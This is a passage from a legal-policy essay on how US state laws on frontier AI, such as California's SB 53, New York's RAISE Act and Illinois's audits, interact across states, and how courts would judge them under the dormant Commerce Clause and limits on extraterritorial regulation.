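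This evidence is only moderately reassuring about AI. People who live near a polluting factory can see or smell the damage and complain to their own legislators. If someone stole a frontier model and used it in an attack, most of the victims would live outside the state that had failed to require better security, and nobody would know who they were until the attack.

### The California effect and SB 53

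In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called a large state's influence on national products the "California effect," a name that comes from California's limits on car emissions. Carmakers often found it cheaper to build one cleaner car for the whole country than to build a separate version for California. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Charles Shanor compares the resulting rise in car prices in other states to pollution drifting downwind. People in those states also got cleaner air, which the comparison leaves out.

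The effect can be conservative or liberal. Gerken and Dawson describe how the Texas school board's demands make textbooks in other states more conservative. Even a small state can have this influence if making a separate version for it is expensive enough. After Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, General Mills announced in 2016 that it would label its products nationwide because separate packaging for Vermont would have been too expensive.

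SB 53 is a test of whether the same thing happens with AI safety frameworks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply. It published a new Frontier Compliance Framework, which it said would serve SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Anthropic therefore did not write the framework for California alone.

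OpenAI may have done the same. The website TensorFeed reports that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 alongside its voluntary Preparedness Framework, though this is weaker evidence than a statement from the company. If the report is correct, two leading developers now keep one document for regulators and another for commitments that they can revise more freely.

A common framework does not prove that California changed how developers work. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Developers also had to consider European law, which may have shaped a common framework as much as California's law did. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* calls the European Union's rules on general-purpose models the closest existing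 legislation to SB 53 and advises companies to consider both together.

The clearest contribution of California's SB 53 is making developers' published frameworks enforceable, which gives users in Ohio some protection even though Ohio has no such statute. That protection could shrink if developers put their more ambitious promises in voluntary documents. Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, will better test whether one state's rules affect people in other states, because they go beyond what the other states require. If the audits lead a developer to improve its controls, the developer will probably improve them for everyone.

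### How much does the patchwork cost?

Industry groups say that a patchwork of state laws is already slowing AI. CCIA, a technology trade association, counts 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 and 131 that became law (*$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws*, 2025). The number of enacted laws matters more, but it depends on what counts as an AI law. Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) gives 159 for 2025, and the Consumer Federation of America, which disputes the patchwork claim, gives 219 from another database.

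Most of these laws do not regulate AI companies. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) examined 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that rejects the claim that state AI laws form a dangerous patchwork. Only 33, in 12 states, contained rules specifically for developers or deployers. Many of the others funded research, paid for training or governed the state's own use of AI.

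Laws on frontier development are even rarer. By July 2026, Babwah Brennen had found only one besides the three frontier laws, Connecticut's protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that only five to eight companies meet SB 53's tests for a large developer, the group with the heaviest duties.

State laws can also differ without conflicting. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadlines in all three states, and it can complete the extra forms, pay the fees and undergo the audit without breaking any of the laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of frontier rules up to June 2026, found the same four measures recurring in American and foreign legislation. The strictest state proposals had failed, and the ones that passed resembled what companies already did.

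The differences are greater for consumer products. States passed 14 laws on companion chatbots and similar services in the first half of 2026, and Babwah Brennen found a partisan divide over age checks and parental supervision. Schruers also used an online safety example when he described a conflict to the panel that Keith covered. He said some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they may collect or keep for that purpose. A company might satisfy both requirements by checking a document and deleting it, but that would add work and legal risk. These problems are real for a start-up with a chatbot, but they provide little evidence about whether the three frontier laws conflict.

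CCIA estimates a much larger total cost than this evidence suggests. It says federal preemption would save the federal government $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. Of this, $39 billion would come from cheaper contracts for professional services, on which the government would spend about $1.3 trillion over the decade. CCIA assumes that AI makes workers who use it 15 percent more productive and that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 percent saving, which CCIA assumes contractors would pass on in lower prices.

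The remaining $561 billion is extra tax revenue. To calculate it, CCIA takes a Penn Wharton projection that AI will raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and credits the entire gain to preemption. That would make sense only if AI added nothing to growth while state laws remained in force. Under CCIA's own 20 percent assumption, if economic gains rose in proportion to adoption, five-sixths of them would arrive without preemption, and the extra revenue would be about $94 billion. Even that figure depends on the 20 percent assumption, for which CCIA offers no evidence.

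Six months before the $600 billion estimate, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the savings at up to $269 billion, using a different growth forecast and a higher figure for workers' productivity. Neither estimate subtracts any benefits of the state laws that Congress would displace. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the $600 billion figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions, not an independent estimate.

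CFO Dive notes that CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, so it has an interest in the answer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, reports in *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) that Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act through CCIA and other groups. CCIA could still be right about the costs, but this calculation does not establish them.

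Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a separate industry estimate that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output under SB 205. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so the estimate is outdated. The prospect of such losses may have helped persuade legislators to change the law.

### Can conflict between states be useful?

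*The Political Safeguards of Horizontal Federalism* (Gerken and Holtzblatt 2014) argues that lawyers are too hostile to spillovers from one state's laws into other states. Scholars often accept friction between the states and the federal government as a useful part of democracy, yet they expect courts to stop similar friction between states. Gerken and Holtzblatt would stop the damaging spillovers and leave many others to politics. Courts would have a limited role, mainly where politics is unlikely to produce a solution.

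This argument depends on how spillovers change political incentives. If no state has acted, opponents of a rule can get everything they want by blocking it in Congress. Once a large state has imposed the rule on their products, blocking a federal law no longer protects them, so they have a reason to negotiate. Conflict between states also helps people who are outvoted at home. A Texan who wants stricter car emissions limits may get little attention from Texas politicians, but California's voters can put the issue before those politicians anyway.

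Gerken and Dawson use California's egg law as an example. The state banned the sale of eggs from hens kept in cramped cages, even if the hens were in other states, and egg producers complained that they had to buy new cages or lose a huge market. By 2012 Congress was considering a bill to apply California's standard nationally, and large farming companies had begun to compromise with animal welfare groups, but the bill still did not pass. Vermont's food labeling rule did lead to a federal law in 2016, but that law replaced it with a weaker rule that let companies put the information behind a scannable code.

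State AI legislation has helped start the kind of bargaining that Gerken and Holtzblatt describe. In July 2026 a Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the largest AI developers that would have barred states from adding certain duties. In November its Democratic sponsor released an outline that would preserve state laws that are more protective, Broadband Breakfast reports. No federal statute has resulted yet, and the three panellists at the December event doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive one within a year.

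Law & Liberty's *Con "Law" Theory, New Haven-Style* replies that the theory stretches the word "spillover" too far by applying it to one state copying another's successful policy, a change in market prices, and a state using its power to coerce people elsewhere. It also says the Constitution already sorts many of these cases: states may legislate for their own citizens but not for others, they must tolerate competition from other states, and Congress has the power to manage much of the rest.

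The objection about definitions is persuasive, because a judge cannot use a theory that treats imitation and coercion alike to decide which to stop. The constitutional rule is harder to apply, because when California regulates a model that Californians use, it legislates for its own citizens but also affects people in other states.

Political conflict also corrects some spillovers better than others. Companies that pay for an excessive testing rule can lobby against it immediately, but the future victims of a lax security rule do not know who they are, so they cannot organise before the harm occurs. Gerken and Dawson argue that people can learn by living under another state's policy. This argument works for egg and car regulations, where legislators can reverse a mistake, but it is weaker where a mistake could lead to a catastrophe.

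### Agreements between states

States can reduce spillovers without waiting for Congress to displace their laws. The least demanding method is mutual recognition, in which one state accepts compliance with another state's rule as compliance with its own. States do this with driving licences. New York could accept an incident report a developer filed in California if it met New York's deadline.

Recognising compliance with another state's law saves duplicate work only where states trust each other's standards. If Illinois accepted California's whole law as equivalent, developers could avoid Illinois's audits by complying with California's law. Illinois could instead recognise only the requirements the two laws share, such as publishing a framework, and still require its own audit. States could model this on the three laws' provisions for accepting equivalent federal rules.

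Uniform laws go further by giving each state the same text. The best-known example is the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales, loans and other business transactions. By the mid-twentieth century, a shipping company working in four states could face four contradictory sets of rules. Gerken and Dawson write that a national body of law commissioners drafted the code, revised it to satisfy different states and left some parts vague to avoid offending powerful groups. Every state adopted all or most of it, although Louisiana left out the article on sales.

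The frontier laws are already partly uniform because New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording. But each legislature can amend its own act, and each state's courts can interpret the same words differently. Uniform wording also doesn't make a rule efficient, since all fifty states could adopt the testing rule that costs the nation more than it gains.

An interstate compact is a binding agreement between states that can create a shared agency. More than forty states belong to a compact that lets a company file a life insurance or related product once with a joint commission instead of seeking approval in each state. A similar commission for AI could receive safety frameworks and incident reports, and the member states could share the cost of its expert staff.

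Article I requires Congress to consent to interstate compacts, but the Supreme Court applies this requirement only to compacts that would increase state power at the expense of federal supremacy. In *U.S. Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), it upheld a tax compact that Congress had never approved. States might therefore be able to coordinate AI reporting without Congress's consent, although an agreement giving a joint agency power over developers nationwide would be more vulnerable to challenge.

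A compact could also get the rejected security rule adopted. The other states would gain 166 after their own costs, so they could compensate the laboratory state for its loss of 6, perhaps by paying for inspections. But each would prefer to let the others pay, and negotiations among dozens of legislatures can take years. A compact binds only its members, so a state with many laboratories could weaken it by staying out, unless the members' rules also covered out-of-state developers that served their residents.

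## How do courts weigh a state rule against its burden on interstate commerce?

A company that objects to a state rule can ask a court to strike it down under the dormant Commerce Clause. The court first considers whether the rule discriminates against out-of-state commerce. If it does not, the company can still win by proving that the rule's burden on interstate commerce far outweighs its local benefits, but companies rarely succeed.

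### Discrimination against outsiders

A state discriminates when it helps its own businesses by burdening out-of-state competitors. New York once barred the sale of out-of-state milk unless the farmers had received New York's minimum price for it. In the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that the rule deprived those farmers of any cost advantage they had, and so worked like a tariff. *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a discussion among appellate lawyers hosted by the venture capital firm a16z, describes two other discriminatory laws that courts struck down. New Jersey had closed its landfills to other states' garbage, and Hawaii had given tax breaks to liquor made from local crops.

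A company that proves a state law discriminates against interstate commerce usually wins, unless the state can show that the law serves a legitimate purpose that it could not serve adequately without discriminating. Maine met this test in 1986, when it defended a ban on importing live baitfish with evidence that the fish carried parasites and that nobody had a workable way to inspect them.

The frontier laws do not discriminate against out-of-state developers, because they apply the same computing and revenue thresholds to every developer, wherever it is based. *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"*, a post by Farlow, a Vanderbilt law student, also finds no discrimination in the main state AI laws. An Illinois law does not become discriminatory because most of the companies it burdens are in California. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil producers from running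 petrol stations, although Maryland had no oil producers of its own, because out-of-state station chains that produced no oil could still compete there.

The RAISE Act's exemption for research at New York colleges is more vulnerable to challenge. The state could not defend it on the ground that universities are non-profit, because in 1997 the Court struck down a Maine tax exemption that disfavoured charities serving mainly people from other states. But few universities, if any, can afford to train models of this size, so nobody may ever bring the claim. If a challenge succeeded, a court could extend the exemption to all colleges, which would leave OpenAI's duties unchanged.

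### The cantaloupe case and the balancing test

The test for laws that treat everyone alike comes from the Supreme Court's *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). A company grew high-quality cantaloupes in Parker, Arizona, and packed them 31 miles away in Blythe, California, in boxes bearing the name of a California packer. An Arizona official wanted buyers to know the fruit came from Arizona, so he ordered the company to pack it before it left the state. Obeying would have required the company to build a packing plant it did not need, for about $200,000. The Court struck down the order because Arizona's interest in improving the reputation of its other growers was too slight to justify that expense.

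Under *Pike*, courts uphold an even-handed law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." They also consider whether the state could have achieved its aim equally well with less effect on commerce. The Supreme Court has been especially suspicious of laws that force a company to do work in the state that it could do more efficiently elsewhere, and has called that burden "virtually per se illegal." A law requiring developers to hire local auditors or train their models in local data centres would therefore be vulnerable to challenge, even if the state had a good reason for it.

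The company challenging the rule must prove its case, starting with a substantial burden on interstate commerce. If it shows one, the judge weighs that burden against the rule's benefits. The state has to identify a legitimate local interest. It does not have to show that the benefits have already arrived, since "putative" benefits are expected ones, but it may lose if the company presents strong evidence against them and the state cannot rebut it.

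The word "local" is a problem for rules against catastrophes, which mostly protect people elsewhere. When the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law on corporate takeovers in 1982, it gave no weight to the law's protection of shareholders who lived outside Illinois. Suppose a state with 12 percent of the population and no laboratories adopted the invented rule on securing model weights, which cost 40 nationwide and brought benefits of 200. Nearly all the cost would fall on other states, while the local benefit would be 24. A judge who counted only local benefits would weigh 24 against a burden of about 40, even though the nation would gain 160. The burden may not be "clearly" excessive, but the comparison makes a very good rule look doubtful. The balancing test works better on the invented testing rule, which brought local benefits of 15, cost people elsewhere 90 and left the nation worse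 off.

### Why safety rules for trains and trucks fell

States have lost some of these cases even when they were defending safety rules. In *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that limited passenger trains to 14 cars and freight trains to 70. Evidence from a long trial showed that longer trains were standard on main lines elsewhere and that more than nine-tenths of Arizona's rail traffic crossed state lines. Southern Pacific had to break up and reassemble its trains, and it ran over 30 percent more trains in Arizona than it otherwise would have. The law cost the two railroads that crossed the state about $1 million a year. Arizona argued that shorter trains were safer, but running more of them also caused accidents, as Karst's encyclopedia entry *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* notes, and the Court was not persuaded that the law reduced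 the danger at all.

In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to use a particular mudguard. The mudguard cost $30 or more per vehicle, but the Court would not have struck the law down for that alone, according to Gordon's encyclopedia entry *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines, Inc.* (1986). The mudguard also differed from those allowed in at least 45 other states, according to FindLaw's summary, and Arkansas had outlawed it. Changing mudguards on the way into Illinois took two to four hours and could be very dangerous. Illinois could not show a safety advantage large enough to outweigh these burdens on interstate trucking.

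Wisconsin lost *Raymond Motor Transportation v. Rice* in 1978 over a rule that generally barred trucks longer than 55 feet unless they had a permit. The trucking companies presented evidence that 65-foot trucks pulling two trailers were just as safe, and the state offered almost no evidence in reply. Wisconsin had also made exceptions that mainly benefited its own industries, which suggested that safety was not its only concern.

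Iowa defended a similar ban more seriously in *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), but the trial judge found that the banned 65-foot double trailers were as safe as the 55-foot trucks Iowa allowed. Most nearby states permitted the longer trucks. A company that used them had to drive around Iowa or move its cargo into smaller trucks, and the extra driving could cause accidents. Iowa let cities on its borders admit the longer trucks, so some of its residents could benefit from them while through traffic went elsewhere.

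In all four cases, companies had to interrupt or reroute journeys between states, and the evidence for a safety benefit was weak. An AI developer would have a comparable case if one state required something that another prohibited, or if the developer had to alter its model whenever data crossed a state line, but the three frontier laws create neither situation.

### The divided vote in *Pork Producers*

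California voters approved Proposition 12 in 2018. It bans the sale of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, or from their offspring, even if the pigs were raised in other states. Pork producers said it would raise farm costs by 9.2 percent, or more than $13 a pig, and require $290 million to $348 million in new capital. California imports almost all its pork, so most of these costs would initially fall on businesses elsewhere. According to Justice Brett Kavanaugh, California had 13 percent of the national consumer market, too much for many producers to give up.

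The lower courts had dismissed the case before trial, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether the producers' claims, if true, would be enough for the case to proceed. The justices disagreed on two questions.

| Justices | Can judges weigh these costs against these benefits? | Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | California wins |
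| Barrett | No | Yes | California wins |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | California wins |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Lower court should reconsider |

Six justices would still apply the balancing test in cases like this, and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Only four held both views, so the producers lost five to four. All nine justices also rejected a rule that would strike down state laws almost automatically for having effects outside the state.

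Gorsuch thought that comparing the producers' costs with Californians' moral objections was like deciding whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. He also pointed out that producers could change all their farms, keep a separate supply for California, or leave its market, and that other producers might gain the business they lost. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the harm went beyond the cost of compliance. The producers had alleged that the industry was so interconnected that even farmers who did not want to sell to California would have to follow its rules.

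Kavanaugh's point about the 13 percent matters for AI because California has a similar share of the population. If a court treats the cost of leaving a state's market as part of the burden, a large state's laws will be easier to challenge than identical laws in a small one. Gorsuch, writing for three justices, objected that this would give voters in small states more power to regulate sales than voters in large ones.

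Justice Amy Coney Barrett might also treat a safety law differently. In the pork case, she found a substantial burden but thought judges could not weigh it against a moral objection to cruelty. If she thought judges could compare a developer's costs with the deaths or property damage a law prevents, she might join the four justices who wanted the pork case to continue. A developer could then have five votes for a full hearing, though not necessarily for striking down the law.

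Lower courts have to work out which opinion to follow. Kavanaugh regarded the four-justice opinion that found no substantial burden as controlling, while Gorsuch said the result depended equally on his argument against balancing. Paul Mezzina, one of the lawyers on the a16z panel, noted that a judge might therefore have to apply a view of the burden that five justices had rejected. *Big Business Loses Dormant Commerce Clause as Tool Against States*, from the progressive Constitutional Accountability Center, concludes that challenges to neutral laws were already hard to win and are now harder. That prediction seems right, but a challenger with better evidence than the pork producers had could still succeed.

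### A duty to publish a safety framework

A developer that challenged SB 53's duty to publish a framework would probably fail to show a substantial burden. Publishing a framework does not stop a model from crossing state lines, and one document can satisfy several states. Anthropic's statement that SB 53 formalises existing practice would also make it hard to argue that the extra work is a heavy burden. The developer would need records of staff time and legal fees, and preferably evidence that the duty had delayed a release or driven away customers.

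William Jay, another lawyer on the a16z panel, conceded that such duties might not face "a huge obstacle" if courts were only weighing burdens against benefits. He worried more about laws that bar a company from releasing a model anywhere until it has filed disclosures with one state, because the company then needs that state's permission to do business nationally. The registration rules in New York and Illinois raise this concern most directly. A developer would have a stronger case if a dispute over its paperwork delayed a release nationwide, but neither act takes effect until January 2027, so neither could have caused such a delay yet.

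California could argue that published frameworks help officials and outside experts spot weak security before anyone is hurt. SB 53's effect on the risk of catastrophe is very hard to measure, because the law is new and catastrophes are rare. This should not matter much, because a state needs only a modest expected benefit to outweigh a small burden, and writing a document costs little compared with a possible billion-dollar cyberattack.

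### A yearly audit

An audit is a heavier burden because the developer must pay the auditor, give up staff time and take some risk by showing outsiders its confidential controls. It also cannot limit the audit to Illinois, because the same controls protect its model everywhere. A court that heard a challenge before the audits start in 2028 would have to estimate the burden, perhaps based on financial or cybersecurity audits.

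Even high compliance costs might not be enough to invalidate the Illinois law, as the mudguard case shows. The developer would have a stronger case if it proved that another state had imposed a conflicting rule, such as one requiring it to keep confidential what Illinois required it to disclose. If each state only required its own auditor, the developer could obey them all, but it could cite the wasteful duplication as evidence of a burden. Illinois can reply that its law lets developers follow a comparable federal rule instead, which would reduce the burden once such a rule exists.

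Illinois would also have to explain how its audits protect people even though auditors do not have to test the model. Auditors could catch a developer that failed to provide the strong security it had promised, but they might miss a danger that the developer's framework never mentioned. Evidence that similar audits had found serious failures in other industries would help the state. A developer could respond with evidence that those audits mostly produced paperwork, but it would still have to prove that the burden on interstate commerce was clearly excessive.

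### A ban on training above a compute threshold

Suppose a state banned data centres within its borders from training any model with more than 10^27 operations. Developers would train elsewhere, and much of the loss would fall on local data centre owners and workers, who could complain to the state's legislators. The burden on interstate commerce might be large only if the state had a big share of the country's computing capacity. But the ban would do little for safety, because residents would be exposed to the same models after developers trained them in other states. Arizona lost its train case partly because its rule did not clearly make anyone safer.

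The state might instead ban companies from offering such models to its residents, wherever the training took place. That ban would be closer to Proposition 12. A developer could offer an older model in that state and its newest one elsewhere, or it could leave the state's market. Local users would lose the most, and the Court has given little weight to burdens that fall on the voters who chose a law. A developer could respond with evidence of harm to national employers that need one model in all their offices. Its claim would be much stronger if it could not reliably separate the state's users from everyone else.

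The state would need evidence that models above the threshold were considerably more dangerous than those below it, and that testing or better security would not protect people as well. This evidence would be much more contested than the developer's records of lost sales. Although compute is easy to count, it is only a rough guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. Courts are therefore more likely to strike down the ban than a disclosure duty or an audit requirement, although justices who reject balancing might uphold it anyway.

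### a16z's argument against rules on development

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that several state proposals burden commerce far more than they help residents. They wrote the post for a16z, which invests in AI companies and has an interest in looser rules. They propose that Congress regulate the national AI market and that states punish harmful uses such as fraud and discrimination.

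Perault and Ramaswamy's best argument uses Gorsuch's reasoning in *Pork Producers* against AI laws. Pork producers could leave California or keep a separate supply for it, but open-weight publishers cannot control where people use their models. Developers also cannot write a framework about risks in one state alone. And companies that offer free chatbots have no price to raise, so they warn that a state law could end free access for everyone. The point about open weights is strong. The warning about free access needs evidence that compliance costs are large compared with what companies already spend on free users, and the post gives no figure for the cost of a framework or a frontier audit. Its main cost estimate, possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year, is for California's local agencies under a different bill, and a state's spending on its own agencies is not a burden on interstate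 commerce.

Perault and Ramaswamy are especially concerned about start-ups, which may not have a lawyer. They cite a study finding that Europe's privacy law cut small companies' profits by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent. That comparison was more relevant to the New York bill they were criticising than to the version later enacted. The bill set its threshold by the cost of training and could have blocked a model's release. The enacted version exempts start-ups from its main duties and sets no technical standard.

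Critics also doubt that paperwork improves safety, since a malicious developer could complete every form and still release a dangerous model. They add that studying catastrophic risks could take time away from fixing everyday problems. Both are possible, but a developer that breaks its published framework violates the law, and an incident report can alert officials to a danger they would otherwise have missed. The enacted disclosure duties cost so little to meet that even these modest benefits should satisfy *Pike*.

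Their account of *Pork Producers* overstates the threat the balancing test poses to states. It says the four dissenting justices would have struck down Proposition 12, but they would only have sent the case back for a lower court to consider.

Farlow suggests that state AI laws could together form a patchwork severe enough to halt development, which would be a clearly excessive burden. Courts consider how a law interacts with those of other states, as *Bibb* shows. But a developer would have to identify an actual conflict between the challenged law and another state's, and the number of AI laws would not prove one.

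### Cato's "obstruction" proposal

An essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes adding a different limit on state power. Under its "obstruction doctrine," states could not restrict access to national markets, hinder the federal government's response to problems that need national attention, or interfere with national projects such as major infrastructure. The essay traces the idea to *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which the Supreme Court faulted a state for deciding who could use its highways instead of how they used them. It also relies on *Southern Pacific*, *Raymond* and *Kassel*.

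These cases give the proposal some support. In *Southern Pacific*, the Supreme Court said that only Congress could practically set train lengths, because the railways needed a uniform rule. A judge who believed that AI training also needed a uniform rule might find a state rule invalid without weighing its burdens and benefits in detail. But the Court reached its conclusion about trains after a long trial, and in all three cases the state's evidence of a safety benefit was weak or missing. The cases do not establish that a state must stay out of a subject just because it is nationally important.

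*Pork Producers* makes the Cato Institute essay's proposal harder to accept. The Supreme Court noted that it had rarely used the dormant Commerce Clause to bar states from regulating a whole field, and only when different rules would impede the flow of goods. "Pigs are not trucks or trains," Gorsuch wrote. An AI service crosses state lines as easily as a truck, so a law that blocked the service at the border might resemble the transport cases, but a duty to publish a document does not interrupt the service. The essay acknowledges that no single source endorses its doctrine and presents it as the start of a research project, so the essay is a poor basis for predicting how courts will rule now.

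### Congress does not face the same test

The dormant Commerce Clause does not bind Congress, so developers could not use *Pike* to challenge a federal audit requirement, however expensive it was. If Congress banned training above a compute threshold, a judge would not weigh the industry's losses against the expected gain in safety.

In a footnote to *Southern Pacific*, the Supreme Court gave one reason for treating states differently. People outside a state have little political influence over the legislators whose laws burden them. This reason applies more strongly to Illinois's law than to California's, because many of the developers that California's law burdens are based in the state and can lobby its legislature.

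Congress can also allow states to impose burdens that courts would otherwise strike down. In 1945 it passed a statute leaving the regulation and taxation of insurance to the states. The next year the Supreme Court upheld a South Carolina tax on out-of-state insurers that did not apply to local ones, which courts would ordinarily have struck down as discriminatory. Congress must make such permission unmistakably clear. The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill does not meet that standard, although Farlow treats it as a congressional blessing for those laws. The Senate declined to block state laws, but Congress did not enact a statute authorising them to burden interstate commerce. If Congress passed a statute expressly allowing states to audit frontier developers, a developer could no longer challenge those audits under *Pike*, but it could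 still claim that they violated its right to free speech.

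## May a state regulate AI development that takes place outside it?

A state law that passes the balancing test can still exceed the state's authority if it is extraterritorial, meaning that it regulates conduct wholly outside the state. For example, if Illinois ordered an audit of a Texas laboratory that had no customers in Illinois, the laboratory could argue that Illinois has no authority over it, however little the audit cost. Courts agree that the Constitution limits extraterritorial laws, but they disagree about how strict the limit is and which clause it comes from.

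### Takeovers, liquor and beer

The modern rule began with *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982). MITE, a Connecticut-based company, offered to buy an Illinois manufacturer's shares from its shareholders. Illinois required MITE to register the offer with a state official, who could block it even for shareholders in other states. A majority of the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois takeover law because its burden on interstate commerce outweighed its benefits. Four justices added that Illinois could not directly regulate share sales wholly outside the state.

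*The Dormant Commerce Clause and Geolocation*, an extract on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy from a draft article by the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh, cites two later cases about alcohol prices. *Brown-Forman Distillers v. New York State Liquor Authority* (1986) concerned a New York law that required distillers to file a price list each month and affirm that they charged no less in any other state. A distiller that had filed its June prices could not offer a discount in New Jersey in mid-June without breaking its promise to New York. *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989) concerned a Connecticut law that tied the price of out-of-state beer to prices in bordering states.

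The Court struck down both laws because they controlled prices in other states and took away whatever price advantages buyers there had. It also objected that a seller needed one state's approval before making a sale in another. The registration rules in New York and Illinois are less vulnerable to this objection, because a developer must file a statement but need not wait for approval.

The Court also described the rule much more broadly in *Healy*. It said a state could not apply its law to commerce wholly outside its borders, even if that commerce affected people in the state, or enforce a law whose practical effect was to control conduct elsewhere. Taken literally, this would invalidate much ordinary regulation. For example, McDonald's writes its franchise contracts to comply with the laws of many states, as Goldsmith and Volokh point out, although it may do most of that work at its headquarters.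 In 2003 the Court upheld a Maine drug rebate programme and suggested that the rule covered only laws that control prices in other states or tie local prices to them. But it did not withdraw the broad language, and companies kept citing that language.

### What *Pork Producers* rejected and left open

The pork producers who challenged California's Proposition 12 relied on that language to argue for an "almost per se" rule, a nearly automatic ban on state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere. The Supreme Court replied that the liquor and beer cases had been about discrimination, because New York and Connecticut had tried to deprive outsiders of a competitive advantage. Virtually every state law has some effect beyond the state's borders, so the producers' rule would have threatened many laws that courts had long accepted. Higher costs on farms in Iowa were therefore not enough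 to invalidate a law about pork sold in California.

*Edgar* was harder to explain as a case about discrimination. In a footnote reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Territoriality Principle Without a Clause*, Justice Gorsuch wrote that the Illinois law had directly regulated out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to Illinois, while Proposition 12 covered only pork that companies chose to sell in California. He added that some critics saw *Edgar* as less about commerce than about "the Constitution's horizontal separation of powers", meaning the division of authority among the states, but he did not decide whether they were right.

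The blog post objects that no clause of the Constitution sets out this separation. Lawyers assume that Michigan cannot ban the manufacture of cigarettes in North Carolina, but the Constitution does not say so directly. Justice Kavanaugh, in his separate opinion, named three clauses that laws like California's might violate:

- The Import-Export Clause restricts state taxes on imports and exports. According to *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality*, a law review article, courts have never applied it to trade between states.
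- The Privileges and Immunities Clause protects citizens of other states from discrimination. It would not help most developers, since a corporation is not a "citizen" under this clause.
- The Full Faith and Credit Clause makes states respect one another's laws and judgments, but the article says it has lost most of its force in recent years.

Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Limits Challenges to State Laws and Regulatory Authority* advises companies to consider all three. A developer would probably have a stronger argument under the Due Process Clause. Together with the Full Faith and Credit Clause, it bars a state from applying its law to conduct outside its borders unless the state has a "significant contact" with that conduct. The test is fairly lenient, but a state with no connection to the developer or the model would struggle to meet it.

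Whether Congress can lift the limit on extraterritorial state laws depends on which clause the limit comes from. Congress can authorise states to burden interstate commerce, as it did for insurance in 1945, but it cannot authorise them to violate due process. If the limit comes from the Commerce Clause, Congress could by statute let Illinois audit laboratories in Texas. If it comes from due process, Illinois still could not audit a laboratory that had no significant contact with the state, though Congress could itself order the audit.

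### Drug sales outside Maryland and Minnesota

The outcome of drug-price cases depends on which sale a state is regulating. Generic drug makers usually sell in bulk to national wholesalers, which resell to pharmacies, so a pill may be sold between two companies in other states before it reaches a patient in Baltimore. Maryland banned price gouging by makers of drugs "made available for sale" in the state. Knowledge Ecology International's *4th Circuit finds Maryland price-gouging law unconstitutional* explains that this wording did not limit the law to sales in Maryland. The Fourth Circuit's *Assoc. for Accessible Medicine v. Brian Frosh* (2018) struck down the law because it directly regulated the price of sales elsewhere. Schlanger and Kirschenbaum (2018) report in *Fourth Circuit Finds Maryland Price Gouging Law Unconstitutional* that the vote was two to one.

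Minnesota passed a nearly identical law in 2023. It covered only drugs that reached consumers in Minnesota, but it penalised the manufacturer and not the pharmacy. In the Eighth Circuit's *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), the state conceded that if a Colorado manufacturer charged a New Jersey wholesaler too much and the drugs ended up in Minnesota, the manufacturer would owe a penalty. The court held that the law probably violated the dormant Commerce Clause because Minnesota was controlling the price of a sale between companies in two other states. It said the challengers did not have to prove discrimination.

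The decision is open to criticism. The Supreme Court had explained its earlier price cases as cases about discrimination, yet the Eighth Circuit relied on them to strike down Minnesota's law without finding that it discriminated. The Eighth Circuit also compared the law to the one in *Edgar*, which Gorsuch had described as reaching people with no connection to the state. The drug makers, by contrast, held Minnesota licences, and the law applied only when their drugs reached Minnesota patients. The court had a stronger basis for saying that *Pork Producers* had not overruled the price cases.

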